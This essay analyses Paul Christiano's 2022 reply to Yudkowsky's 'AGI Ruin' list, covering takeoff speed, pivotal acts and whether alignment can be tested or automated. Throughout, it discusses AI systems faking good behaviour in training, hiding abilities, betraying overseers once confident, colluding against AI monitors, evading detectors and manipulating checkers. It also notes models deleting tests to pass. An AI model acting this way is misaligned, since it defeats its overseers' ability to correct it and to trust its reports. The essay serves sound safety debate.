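# Paul Christiano's "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer" as a model of structured disagreement

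## Yudkowsky's list and the reply Christiano wrote

AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky posted *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* on the discussion site LessWrong on 5 June 2022. It has 43 points, most of them reasons to expect that AI will kill everyone. Paul Christiano, also an AI researcher, replied on 19 June with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which contains numbered lists of 19 agreements and 27 disagreements, and a short critique of how Yudkowsky argues.

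Both posts are about alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had worked on it for 21 years by his own count. Christiano was a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In an interview with him for the podcast AXRP, Filan (2021) mentioned Christiano's PhD in learning theory and his time at OpenAI, where he came to run the language model alignment team.

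Christiano and Yudkowsky wanted different things from an aligned AI. *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, AI Impacts' summary of a 2019 interview, reports that Christiano aims for aligned systems that can compete with unaligned ones, whereas MIRI would settle for an AI with very narrow capabilities. A narrow AI is enough if you only need it to do one thing, which is close to what Yudkowsky asks for in his list. The two had already argued in a series of debates a few months before the list appeared, and both offered to answer readers' questions in a follow-up, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022).

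### What Yudkowsky argued

Yudkowsky opens by apologizing for the format. He had failed several times to write a well-organized case, so he settled for a "poorly organized list of individual rants". He also skips the basics and assumes that readers already accept orthogonality (a system can be highly intelligent and have practically any goal) and instrumental convergence (systems with very different goals tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival). Someone who had been citing the list, but found it long and heavy on open technical problems, wrote *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) to try to fill that gap for newcomers.

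In his preamble, Yudkowsky sets a low bar for alignment. He would accept an AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's) that could carry out one world-changing engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He also thinks alignment is possible, and that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares the problem to choosing an activation function, a component of neural networks. For decades researchers used a complicated and fragile one, the sigmoid, before they discovered that max(x, 0) works much better. He expects alignment researchers to still have only the equivalent of sigmoids on the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs an AI able to overpower humanity, when nobody could undo a failure.

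In Section A (points 1 to 9), Yudkowsky argues that nobody can avoid the problem. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing itself, so he sees no reason for AI to stall at human level. He thinks a sufficiently capable system could email DNA sequences to a laboratory, persuade someone to mix the proteins that came back, and use them to build lethal nanotechnology. Restraint by the leading developers would only delay the danger, because two years after one of them can destroy the world, five others can. He concludes that somebody must use a powerful AI for a "pivotal act", a single action that stops anyone else from building an unaligned one. His usual example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on, though he says he doesn't advocate this and chose it to show how powerful the AI would have to be.

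Section B (points 10 to 36) contains the technical case, which starts from distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which an AI is trained and those in which people use it. Developers can't let a system try lethal actions and then mark them wrong, so they have to train it while it is too weak to be dangerous, and its good behavior then has to carry over to when it is strong. Yudkowsky argues that it won't, and his main evidence is human evolution, in which natural selection favored the spread of genes but produced a species that invented contraception.

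Yudkowsky is also pessimistic about interpretability, the work of finding out what a neural network is computing by examining its internals. He says that nobody can do it well enough, and that training a system against a detector of bad thoughts partly selects for bad thoughts the detector misses. He thinks using AIs to police each other fails too, because clever enough AIs could strike a deal. In Section C (37 to 43), he attacks the research field, accusing its members of choosing problems on which they can appear to succeed.

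The points overlap a good deal, and *Summary of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities"* is one reader's attempt to regroup them by theme. The core comes down to something like this:

1. AI will far exceed human ability, and an unaligned system that far ahead could kill everyone.
2. Holding back doesn't help for long, since other developers catch up. Somebody has to use a dangerous AI to stop the rest.
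3. That first dangerous use has to go right, because there is no second attempt.
4. Training under safe conditions won't secure this. A system's abilities will carry over to dangerous conditions and its good behavior won't.
5. People can't catch the failure beforehand by looking inside the system, checking its output or setting other AIs to watch it.

Yudkowsky attributes practically all of the lethality to premise 3. That seems slightly off, since having only one try isn't much of a problem if your method works, and premise 4 gives a reason to think it won't.

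### The form of the reply

Christiano describes his post as not exhaustive and written in the same rambling style as Yudkowsky's list. He begins with the agreements. The disagreements follow under the heading "Mostly stated without argument", and he does leave most of them unargued. In the next section, "My take on Eliezer's takes", he says Yudkowsky's assertions are far more confident than his arguments support.

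Only four of the 27 disagreements cite a lethality by number (11, 13, 35 and 41). In the others, Christiano paraphrases Yudkowsky's position or borrows a phrase from it, so you need to know the original to judge whether he has it right. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who is mostly critical of Christiano's side of the argument, wrote in *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (2023) that the reply was hard to follow in places because he answers Yudkowsky without first restating him. She still thought he had touched on most of the key points of contention.

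The most technical part of Christiano's reply is a footnote answering point 41, where Yudkowsky observed that nobody else had written such a list and took this as a sign that almost nobody else could. Christiano's counterexample is ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report truthfully what it knows when people can't check the answer. He counts at least ten difficulties in the report that are as serious as the twenty or so technical ones on Yudkowsky's list, with about half of them overlapping, and lists ten from memory.

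Some items clearly overlap with Yudkowsky's list. If developers define a goal in terms of what cameras and other sensors show, an AI can meet it by tampering with the sensors, which is roughly his points 18 and 19. If people grade the answers, the AI learns the graders' mistakes too, which is his point 20. Other items have no obvious counterpart in the list. Suppose developers hope that honesty is the quickest way to answer, and so penalize slow computation. The trained system may contain a process that searches for a way of answering. If the search takes up most of the running time, the system minimizes total running time by using whichever method it finds first, even a slow one, and the penalty no longer favors honesty.

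The footnote partly answers point 41. One commenter skimmed the ELK report and found no central list of difficulties. Christiano replied that the report states one problem at the top and then works through possible solutions and what goes wrong with each, so the difficulties were there but scattered. They also cover only the technical topics of section B, not those of sections A and C. Still, Yudkowsky had said that the field lacked the ability to find such problems unprompted, and ARC had been finding them before he published.

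### The 19 agreements

In a comment under the post, Christiano said he put the agreements first partly so that nobody would think he was arguing that everything is fine. He added that the agreements include many of the claims most relevant to urgency.

They are not polite concessions. Christiano thinks there is a good chance that AI systems will deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity, and that this could take the form of an abrupt coup with little opportunity to resist. Handing AI control of killer robots might speed up such a coup, but by less than a year, he guesses. He expects AI to become "wildly superhuman" with no strong technical barrier around human level. As for takeoff, the passage from AI with a large effect on the world to AI that transforms it, he thinks years likelier than decades and sees a real chance of months. (Agreements 1, 7, 8, 10 and 11.)

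Christiano is nearly as pessimistic about how people will respond to the danger. He thinks there may never be a consensus that it is real, and even if there is, governments may still do something useless. People prefer to discuss who gains power from AI, or accidents that sound less like science fiction. A policy of not building powerful AI would need international coordination of a kind that has often failed even when the stakes were clearer. In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would rise to a challenge like this, and COVID lowered his estimate.

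A commenter who accepted all that still saw a decent chance of a useful response, pointing out that some governments, such as Taiwan's, had handled the first months of COVID well. Another objected that a virus can't fight back intelligently and that the world already had experience with pandemics. The objection seems right, but it doesn't refute the first commenter's claim, which was only that people are capable of responding sensibly.

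Christiano agrees that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties and that no current plan is likely to work without a lot of modification. He adds that alignment may turn out to be unfairly hard, because people work on it for its importance, whereas academics usually choose questions that are just within reach.

Agreements 9, 15 and 16 need more explanation, because they give away much of Yudkowsky's technical case.

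In agreement 9, Christiano doubts that practical feedback will correct mistaken views of alignment the way a collapsed bridge corrects a bad theory of bridges. Companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so a firm with a mistaken view of it could go on selling a good product until its systems were powerful enough to be dangerous. People will therefore have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning to answer the highest-level questions. One commenter disagreed with both Christiano and Yudkowsky, arguing that many products do depend on alignment, since nobody can deploy a smart power grid that keeps doing unsafe things. That is true of failures customers notice, but Christiano is worried about failures that stay hidden while the product works.

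Developers train an AI by scoring its behavior and using an automatic procedure called gradient descent to adjust the network's internal numbers so that the score improves. In agreement 15, Christiano accepts that this doesn't in general produce a system whose own aim is a high score. He adds that a capable system with almost any goal has a reason to score well if it can work out that a poor score will lead to its being altered, because scoring well preserves its influence over what happens later. A system that shares its developers' aims would then behave the same throughout training as one that doesn't, and developers couldn't use the score to tell them apart. Yudkowsky reaches a similar conclusion through an analogy with evolution that Christiano thinks is weak.

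Agreement 16 explains why imitation doesn't solve this. Say a developer collects examples of what a person would do when trying to be nice, and trains an AI to copy them. The examples come from a physical process, in this case a person with habits who makes mistakes. When the person's recorded action differs from the kind one, a system that models the person predicts the data better than a system that has learned kindness, so gradient descent favors it. The AI eventually learns an accurate model of the process that produced its examples. One commenter, who endorsed almost everything else in the post, accepted the general point but would have wanted details of the system and its training before saying whether it would learn kindness or a model of the person, and expected to stay uncertain even then.

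Agreement 14 belongs with these. Christiano doubts that anyone could build a reward signal that would be safe for an arbitrarily smart AI to pursue as hard as possible. He hopes instead for a signal that gets smarter alongside the AI being trained.

Readers were still arguing about this in the comments on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*. One pointed out that current models are less likely than earlier ones to delete a program's tests to get a passing result. He took this as evidence that developers can steer a system toward real success rather than the appearance of it. Another held that nobody knows what preferences these systems have or has a reliable way to choose them. The drop in cheating is good news about behavior. But if agreement 15 is right, a capable system would learn to stop deleting tests whatever its goals were, so the drop can't show what those goals are.

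### What the agreements leave in dispute

Christiano accepts some parts of the five premises and rejects others. He accepts premise 1 and agrees that the first critical try has to succeed. He grants that holding back is hard, but rejects the pivotal act because he thinks aligned AIs could reduce the danger bit by bit, for instance by advancing alignment research or demonstrating the risk convincingly. On premise 4, he concedes that good scores don't reveal motives, but he denies that good behavior must survive one great leap from weak systems to strong ones, since developers will keep training as capability rises. He disputes premise 5 on the grounds that checking an idea is much easier than producing it in virtually every field. He also expects AI to help substantially with research before it can overpower anyone.

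These differences add up to a very large gap in estimated risk. In the same comment thread, Christiano put the risk of "losing control of the universe" through AI at about 20%, and the risk of extinction a bit lower. He contrasted the 20% with 99.99%, his figure for the extreme view. Yudkowsky gives no such number in the list, though he does write of a probability of "roughly 1". In odds, 20% is 1 to 4 and 99.99% is 9,999 to 1, so the two differ by a factor of about 40,000.

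None of this was in the post, which gives no overall probability of disaster. One reader thanked Christiano for the 20% estimate and said they would have guessed anything between 30% and 90%. In 2023 he gave fuller estimates, including a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 46% chance that humanity will have somehow irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building AI that makes human labor obsolete. He advised treating these numbers as accurate to half a significant figure.

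## How suddenly AI becomes powerful enough to take over

Yudkowsky's case depends on people facing one AI system far more dangerous than any they have practiced on. Christiano expects that people will already have lived with systems nearly as capable, and Vanessa Kosoy, in her review, traces at least five of his 27 disagreements to that expectation.

### Why weaker systems should come first

Disagreements 2, 3, 4, 10 and 15 add up to a single argument. In Yudkowsky's stories, an AI builds nanotechnology and everyone dies after one failure. Christiano thinks this is what would happen if you were magically handed an extraordinarily powerful AI, but that real developers will build slightly worse ones first. By the time an AI can win with nanotechnology, earlier ones will either have killed people in "more boring ways" or have pushed research far ahead. (Only one of those is good news.)

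Christiano (2018) had already argued in *Takeoff speeds* that it is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, and that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would still transform the economy and warfare.

Yudkowsky answered that essay line by line in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the transcript of one of their debates. He agrees that there is always some precursor, but denies that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the impact. He argues that the Wright brothers built prototypes, but none that flew like the Flyer at an 80% lower speed. He also estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's "tech", yet they don't build spaceships.

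Christiano argues that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for making technology, whereas developers will optimize AI for usefulness, so its usefulness should climb more steadily. Yudkowsky instead concludes that small design changes can sometimes open up a huge range of abilities, because brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans turned out to be general enough for nuclear engineering. Christiano has explained why a jump like the one from chimpanzees to humans needn't happen again, but he hasn't ruled out developers stumbling on one.

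In disagreement 3, Christiano argues that a system is unlikely to make the jump in secret. He says that developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things, so gradient descent selects strongly against any that hold back. Yudkowsky had described a different kind of jump, in which a small gain in ability could cause a large change in behavior. An AI that can hide 95% of what it does has a reason to wait until it can hide everything before it strikes.

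Both can be right. Training penalizes poor performance on the tasks developers set, but not a plan that the AI has put off. Christiano himself says in agreement 15 that AIs with very different goals could all score well. Kosoy adds that even abilities could stay hidden. If an AI were trained on a subject with plenty of data and then used on one with little, it might fail at the second on purpose.

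Disagreement 4 concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AIs improve AI and each improvement makes the next one easier. Christiano expects AIs to do this the way people do research and to get better at it gradually, with no threshold at which a system becomes "smart enough to improve itself". Yudkowsky says humans have no comparable experience, because nobody can read their own source code or run experiments on copies of themselves.

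A commenter under *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* made a similar point about brain size, which would take decades to increase through biotechnology. Christiano replied that the comparison should be with humans improving AI rather than humans improving humans. On that basis, he estimated that further improvements would take "months or years, most likely years".

In disagreement 15, Christiano expects developers to train early powerful AI systems on small tasks with quick feedback, then combine those abilities in large projects that involve many people at first and fewer over time. If he is right, an AI project that could produce nanotechnology would grow out of many smaller successes that people had already seen. Readers disagreed about whether this answers Yudkowsky's point 11. The forecast looks good, though, since developers in 2026 do train their models on huge numbers of short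 tasks.

### Pivotal acts and free energy

If capable AIs arrive gradually, no single one has to save the world. Christiano therefore calls the idea of a pivotal act "misguided". Aligned AIs can help with alignment research, demonstrate the risk, and consume the "free energy" that an unaligned AI could have used to grow explosively.

"Free energy" here means opportunities that nobody has taken yet. Christiano gives no examples, but badly secured computers and profitable work that nobody has automated would qualify. If aligned AIs have already secured the computers and taken the work, a rogue AI has fewer ways to grow.

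Disagreement 6 is about politics. In many of Yudkowsky's pivotal acts, an AI lab gains a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning overwhelming hard power, and uses it for something limited, such as restricting access to powerful computers. Christiano says the same power would let the lab dictate a new world order, and that governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard a covert takeover would be and how strongly states would respond.

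Christiano concedes that winning such a restriction by ordinary political means would be an unusual success, but he still thinks it is much more likely than survival is by Yudkowsky's overall estimate. This is a good argument because, if Yudkowsky is right that building the powerful AI almost certainly kills everyone, even an unpromising political effort can be the better bet. But the restriction would have to hold for long enough, and Yudkowsky thinks restraint only delays the danger unless progress in both hardware and software stops everywhere.

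Kosoy also dislikes the term and prefers "AI defense system", which leaves open what form the defense takes. She still thinks someone has to design an aligned AI capable enough to run it.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, doubts that aligned AIs would be allowed to use up the free energy. Their owners may not trust them enough to let them secure nuclear weapons or improve themselves recursively. Laws and borders would also restrict them. For example, the only workable defense against destructive nanobots might be to release protective ones, which would spread through the biosphere, harm wildlife and cross into other countries. People might well refuse to allow this, while a rogue AI could act without permission.

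Byrnes also mentions goals that no human has, such as removing the oxygen from the atmosphere. Aligned AIs can't preempt a rogue AI by achieving such a goal first. They have to prevent it, which can be much harder than achieving it. A rogue AI could choose whichever attack had the weakest defense.

These are strong objections to relying on free energy alone. They are weaker against Christiano's other two suggestions, research and demonstrations, which require much less trust.

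### What "slow" means

Christiano defines slow takeoff as world output doubling over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The four years have to end before the one year begins. Otherwise every takeoff would count as slow, because any year in which a growing economy doubles is also the last year of a four-year period in which it at least doubled.

An economy growing 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes about 19% annual growth, and doubling in one year takes 100%. So "slow" describes an economy whose growth rate has already risen about sixfold and is about to rise another fivefold.

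Christiano also argued that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner, since weaker systems change the world before superintelligence arrives. Yudkowsky called this phrasing disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the big effects to be further from the present. He also rejected Christiano's picture of a fast takeoff, in which economic growth goes from 3% to 3,000% a year without stopping at 30%. He expects growth to stay at about 5% until everyone dies, with no warning in economic statistics.

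Even in Christiano's "slow" takeoff, AI could go from having a large impact to transforming the world within years, perhaps months (agreement 8). He explained in the comments that "large impact" meant something like AI raising world output by 10% or automating a significant fraction of knowledge work. "Transformed world" meant output doubling every year or two, or a singularity, meaning runaway growth.

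### A second, steeper curve

Christiano often models this kind of growth with a hyperbola, the solution to

dx/dt = kx²

where x could be world output or the level of technology, t is time and k is a constant. Divide both sides by x and you get a growth rate of kx, so the larger x is, the faster it grows in percentage terms. (In exponential growth the percentage stays the same.) The solution is x = 1/(k(T − t)), which becomes infinite at time T. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the model has to fail somewhere before that.

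He has described a simple way to get such a curve. A civilization with spare resources can grow exponentially without any new technology. If its expansion also drives technological progress, the growth rate rises. He thinks the historical acceleration of growth makes this a solid best guess.

If k = 1 and T = 10, with time in years, then x = 1/(10 − t). It starts at 0.1 and doubles after 5 years, again after another 2.5, and again after another 1.25. If x is world output, this is a slow takeoff, because output doubles over the four years from year 2 to year 6, before it first doubles within a single year, from year 8 to year 9.

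Kosoy accepts the hyperbola but suspects there are two. The first represents AI that helps researchers in ordinary ways, such as by improving their tools. The second represents AI designed specifically to improve itself, which starts out worse but grows faster. Christiano already describes technological change this way, with a new method overtaking an old one when the two perform equally well. Kosoy adds that the rate of progress may jump at that point even though the level of performance doesn't.

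Let the second curve be 1/(4(5 − t)), which has k = 4. It starts at 0.05, half the level of the first, and they meet when 10 − t = 4(5 − t), at t = 10/3, where both are at 0.15. Switching from the first curve to the second at that point causes no jump in the level, but the growth rate rises fourfold, from 15% to 60% a year. The blow-up moves from year 10 to year 5, which cuts the time left from nearly seven years to less than two.

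The switch also turns a slow takeoff into a fast one. The first one-year doubling now begins at about t = 3.1, and output rises by only 58% in the four years before it. So a continuous process can fail Christiano's test for a slow takeoff.

Kosoy's objection is weakest on the steepness of the second curve. The fourfold figure is only an illustration, and although she says she has theoretical models suggesting that self-improvement could arrive early and take over, she doesn't set them out in the review. Her objection is still harder to dismiss than the usual talk of thresholds, because she derives it from Christiano's own assumptions.

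### A new kind of AI, and how soon

In a comment under Christiano's post, Byrnes described a kind of AI that might follow the steeper curve. He predicted that the dangerous AI would be more like a brain and would not be a large language model. He expected it to use model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns how the world works and plans actions that will earn it reward.

He asked how long it would take this approach to go from attracting a very large share of the field's attention and money to being able to destroy the world. A couple of years seemed entirely plausible to him, and so did zero, if the leading team's results stayed unimpressive until it had solved the last problems. Ten years seemed too long. He also thought that training such a system would eventually take only a modest number of chips.

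Another commenter pointed out that Christiano could accept "a couple of years", given agreement 8. That length of time does fit his view, but he starts counting when AI already has a large effect on the world. Byrnes starts when one approach becomes popular, and by then AI might have barely affected the economy.

Byrnes restated his view in 2025, saying that many researchers who disagree with him about sudden takeoff, unlike him, expect language models to scale to superintelligence. One of them replied that his forecast of roughly six months to a few years didn't depend much on that expectation. He thought computing power would probably be a key driver of progress whatever the method, and that machine learning's record is evidence about how fast future methods will improve.

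It's hard to say whether better language models support Christiano's view or Yudkowsky's. They raise the standard that a new kind of AI would have to beat before it mattered, which supports Christiano's view, but they could also help somebody invent that new kind of AI.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, said his view was roughly what Christiano's would be if Christiano expected powerful AI much sooner. Christiano asked whether expecting it sooner should change any of his disagreements with Yudkowsky, and put the chance of a singularity at about 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040.

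Kokotajlo thought most of the disagreements would remain, but that if Christiano raised the 2030 figure to 50%, he should also expect a faster takeoff, less competent governments, less progress on alignment and fewer useful warning shots. Kokotajlo then described the future he thought Christiano had in mind. In 2035 humans are still in control, with huge bureaucracies of cheap and very smart AIs working under them. Minor disasters have served as warnings, policymakers take the risk seriously, and the alignment field has had 13 more years to grow. Kokotajlo gave that world a better than even chance of turning out fine, but he didn't expect it to come about.

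### The evidence by late 2026

So far, AI has sped up AI research moderately. Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced its Mythos model, estimates the speed-up of research engineering inside AI companies at around 1.4 times at the start of 2026. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* forecasts a speed-up of about 2 times by early 2027, with AIs succeeding more often than not at tasks that would take a skilled engineer a full day.

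Faster engineering speeds up a project by a smaller factor than it speeds up the engineering, because the other work doesn't speed up as much. If engineering takes half the time on a project and the other half takes as long as before, making engineering 1.4 times faster speeds up the project by only 17%, and making it twice as fast speeds it up by 33%.

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo co-wrote, describes AI automating AI research, followed by a very quick takeoff. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* found that progress on the measurable predictions was at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, which is still extremely fast, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved its forecasts slightly earlier. Its milestones include the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers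 than stop using AI for coding.

All this fits Christiano's account of self-improvement better than Yudkowsky's, because AIs have become useful in research gradually and visibly. But the evidence doesn't rule out faster improvement later, and world output can't yet settle the disagreement, since Yudkowsky predicted normal growth right up until AI takes over.

Economic output may be a poor guide to how suddenly AI improves in any case. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that AI can improve gradually and still have little effect on total output until just before it transforms the economy. Suppose AI accounts for 1% of output and quadruples every year while everything else stands still. Total output grows by 3% in the first year, then 12%, 42% and 118%. This is a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, even though the AI sector's growth rate never changed.

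Christiano has apparently moved toward expecting a fast takeoff. In 2022, Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reported that he gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, leaving about two in three for slow. In the comments on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, Kokotajlo wrote that Christiano had told him a few days earlier that slow takeoff was now only 40% likely. Both figures come from other people's accounts of conversations with him, so they deserve some caution.

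Kokotajlo didn't say why the number had dropped. Shorter timelines could explain it even if he hadn't changed his mind about how smoothly AI improves. If the first one-year doubling starts in January 2030, a four-year doubling would have to start by January 2026 to finish first. Assuming growth of 3% in 2026, growth would have to average about 25% over the next three years.

Someone else in the thread objected that Christiano's "fast" isn't what the word used to mean. The idea he had found completely implausible in 2018 or 2019 was an AI that improves itself within days or months, before anyone has seen anything remotely comparable. Another participant answered that Yudkowsky took no firm position on speed in his 2008 paper on AI risk and mainly insisted on being ready for the fastest plausible case. Either way, a 60% chance of fast takeoff by Christiano's definition doesn't mean Yudkowsky's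 story is 60% likely to be right.

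## Whether alignment can be learned by experiment and with help from AI

In disagreement 1, Christiano agrees that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but he rejects the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. He thinks Yudkowsky often conflates the two claims. The first doesn't imply the second, since something that has to work on its first real use can still be tested beforehand, as when parachute makers run tests with sandbags.

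Christiano points out that researchers already have toy models of alignment failures, standards for interpretability they can't yet meet, and theoretical questions they can't yet answer. But they lack pressure to solve any of this, as he says in agreement 9. He therefore thinks having one critical try makes the institutional problem vastly harder, but doesn't make the scientific one so much harder.

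The best reply is that a weak AI may not behave much like a strong one, whereas a sandbag does fall much like a person. One commenter distinguished AIs that would lose a fight with humanity from AIs that would win. Researchers can experiment only on the first kind and have to guess by analogy how the second would behave. Christiano more or less grants this, since he says that we won't get clear evidence about which analogies are right, so the dispute is about how far to trust them.

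Another commenter on *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* suggested that even perfect use of early experiments might prevent only the really embarrassing failures, and that others nobody could have prepared for could still occur. The risk would then depend on how often those occur and how long people have to live with dangerous AI before automated researchers solve alignment. At a 1% chance of irrecoverable failure per month, the risk is 11% over one year and 45% over five.

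### From cooperation to betrayal

Christiano answers the worry about distribution shift in disagreement 9. He says that no foreseeable way of building AI requires one great leap in intelligence, so developers' methods only have to carry over from each model to a slightly better one.

A commenter accepted this but said the shift that matters is from cooperation to betrayal. A treacherous AI would wait until it was confident of winning, so its developers would never get an example of betrayal to train against.

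Vanessa Kosoy makes a similar objection to disagreement 24, where Christiano says that AIs can police each other even if nobody trusts their incentives. Developers would use gradient descent to select AIs that raise compelling objections to other AIs' proposals. Kosoy replies that an AI might compete properly almost all the time but act differently at one critical moment, for instance by persuading someone to let a dangerous AI out, and that training would correct this behavior too late.

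Gradual progress doesn't help much here. In a later discussion, someone compared the danger to max(x, 0), the function Yudkowsky had used as his example of a simple discovery. If x starts at −50 and rises by one at each step, the danger stays at zero for fifty steps and then begins to grow. Developers can stage fake opportunities for betrayal before that point, but this works only if the AI can't tell the fake opportunities from real ones.

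### Objecting to one version of an idea

Disagreement 13 is about what it takes to show that a line of research will fail. Christiano argues that Yudkowsky's warning about training an AI against a detector of bad thoughts counts against only one use of interpretability, and future researchers can choose others. At a minimum, he says, a critic should address the strongest existing proposals and ask whether the objections will still be hard to overcome once people know more. He adds that Yudkowsky readily assumes future AIs will find some way to cause trouble, but is much less generous about what future humans will find.

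For example, a company could keep the detector out of training and use it only to examine finished models. Training would then put no pressure on the AI to evade it. (Some pressure would return if the company threw away every model that failed and kept going until one passed.)

In disagreement 14, Christiano calls Yudkowsky unreasonably pessimistic about interpretability and mostly ignorant of the field. He agrees that the problem looks hard and that many people are too optimistic, and says he might have sympathized with a moderately confident version of the claim. Interpretability has made some progress since. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions evidence that models reason about whoever is scoring them without writing it down. Researchers could recover this reasoning only from the models' internals. Such evidence is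 useful, but it is far from enough to certify that a model is safe.

Christiano is right about the logic, but somebody still has to find a working version in time and recognize that it works. Yudkowsky's pessimism is easier to defend as a claim about those two steps.

MIRI failed to find a formula for corrigibility, which is an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. In disagreement 11, Christiano says he doesn't think this is much evidence that corrigibility is unworkable, because society has put very little effort into alignment and MIRI couldn't solve most of the problems that established fields routinely solve.

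*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* estimates that alignment has received 3,600 to 27,000 person-years of work so far, compared with more than three million for the rocketry that led to the Moon landings. These estimates are rough because language models produced them. Effort is also a poor guide to difficulty. By the same kind of estimate, P versus NP, the question of whether problems with easily checked answers are also easy to solve, has received only 3,000 to 6,000 person-years and is still open. So Christiano seems about right to conclude that we mostly don't know how hard alignment is.

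He also says that the list doesn't engage with the most serious hopes for alignment (17), and that there are several separate hopes, so they don't all have to work out (21).

### Evolution or animal breeding

In disagreement 18, Christiano calls Yudkowsky's argument from evolution and contraception a weak analogy, because developers can deliberately shape training. He prefers the analogy of animal breeding. If someone bred humans for friendliness and corrigibility, he thinks the resulting humans would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human behavior. If the smartest of these friendly humans ran the breeding program carefully, he thinks it might not break down until abilities were far beyond those of present humans.

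One reader who liked the analogy noted that breeders select for traits they can observe directly, such as docility or size. He added that very altruistic people often want to become more altruistic, so people bred for a trait might choose to strengthen it themselves.

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* gives a more personal example. Its author understands what evolution selected for and has seriously considered becoming a sperm donor, but has never got around to it, which is just what Yudkowsky's point describes. But he also knows roughly how hormones attach him to his wife and child, and he doesn't want to lose that attachment. If AIs are like this, one that understood how its developers had shaped its motives wouldn't necessarily want to escape those motives.

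Kosoy agrees that developers can shape training in principle, but says they lack the theory to do it well. She also thinks breeding friendly humans might be much easier than aligning AI, because friendly humans already exist and aligned superhuman AIs don't. People in a breeding program might also learn to game the breeders' tests.

The last of these objections is the most damaging, because Christiano already accepts in agreement 15 that a capable AI with almost any goal has a reason to score well. Unlike a dog being bred, a sufficiently capable AI could work out what it is being selected for and fake it.

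### Whether people can check an AI's research

In disagreement 7, Christiano says that AI will be useful for alignment research before it is catastrophically dangerous. He expects AIs to generate ideas, notice problems and suggest changes, at first in small ways. He thinks that by the time they can double the pace of AI research, they can also greatly accelerate alignment research. He grants that this doesn't eliminate the problem.

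A lot depends on whether alignment research speeds up as much as AI research. Suppose dangerous AI is four years of research away and alignment also needs four years. If AI research goes twice as fast and alignment research one and a half times as fast, dangerous AI arrives in two years, with only three of the four years' worth of alignment work done.

Kosoy thinks such a gap is possible because a measurable objective may be much easier to specify in AI research than in alignment research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) give a reason for this in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Researchers who want a more capable model can train it, run a benchmark and try again, but those trying to align it need to know whether it will do serious harm once people rely on it, and they can't safely find out by trying.

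Yudkowsky also doubts that humans could check an AI's contributions. Christiano replies in disagreement 19 that checking is far easier than producing in virtually every domain. Another worry is that the AI would manipulate the people checking its work. Christiano argues in disagreement 25 that an AI could easily become good at research before it became good at persuasion, because developers would train it for research.

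John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disagreed that checking work is easier than producing it. He said the hard part in most fields is knowing which questions to ask and what to pay attention to, which takes expertise whether you are producing the work or judging it. He added that good examples are rare because the difficulty is itself hard to see.

Another commenter gave the example of Alfred Kempe's proof that four colors are enough to color any map so that no neighboring regions match. Mathematicians generally accepted the proof for eleven years before someone found the flaw. The commenter pointed out that subtle flaws are much more likely in work designed to deceive you.

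Kempe's flawed proof of the four colour theorem partly supports Christiano's view that checking work is easier than producing it. Kempe published in 1879, Heawood found the mistake in 1890, and nobody produced a correct proof until 1976, so finding the mistake was much easier than solving the problem. But anyone who had staked their life on the proof in its first decade would have been trusting a flawed argument. For alignment, whether people finish checking before they act matters more than whether checking is easier.

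Even Kosoy thinks Christiano is right that checking is easier, and that Yudkowsky fails to acknowledge this. But she doubts that anyone can use this fact to build foolproof alignment methods.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that checking the research could fail even if no AI is trying to sabotage it. Training on human approval removes only the errors people notice. Evidence can also look more independent than it is. Suppose ten papers each indicate that the next model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million if their errors are independent, but 20% if they all depend on a single assumption that has a 20% chance of being false.

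### Automated alignment research in 2026

In the clearest test so far, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to find ways of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, April 2026). This setup stands in for humans supervising AI smarter than themselves. The strong model's main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies people prefer.

They measured success by the share of the performance gap that a method recovered. If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 70% scores 0.5. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

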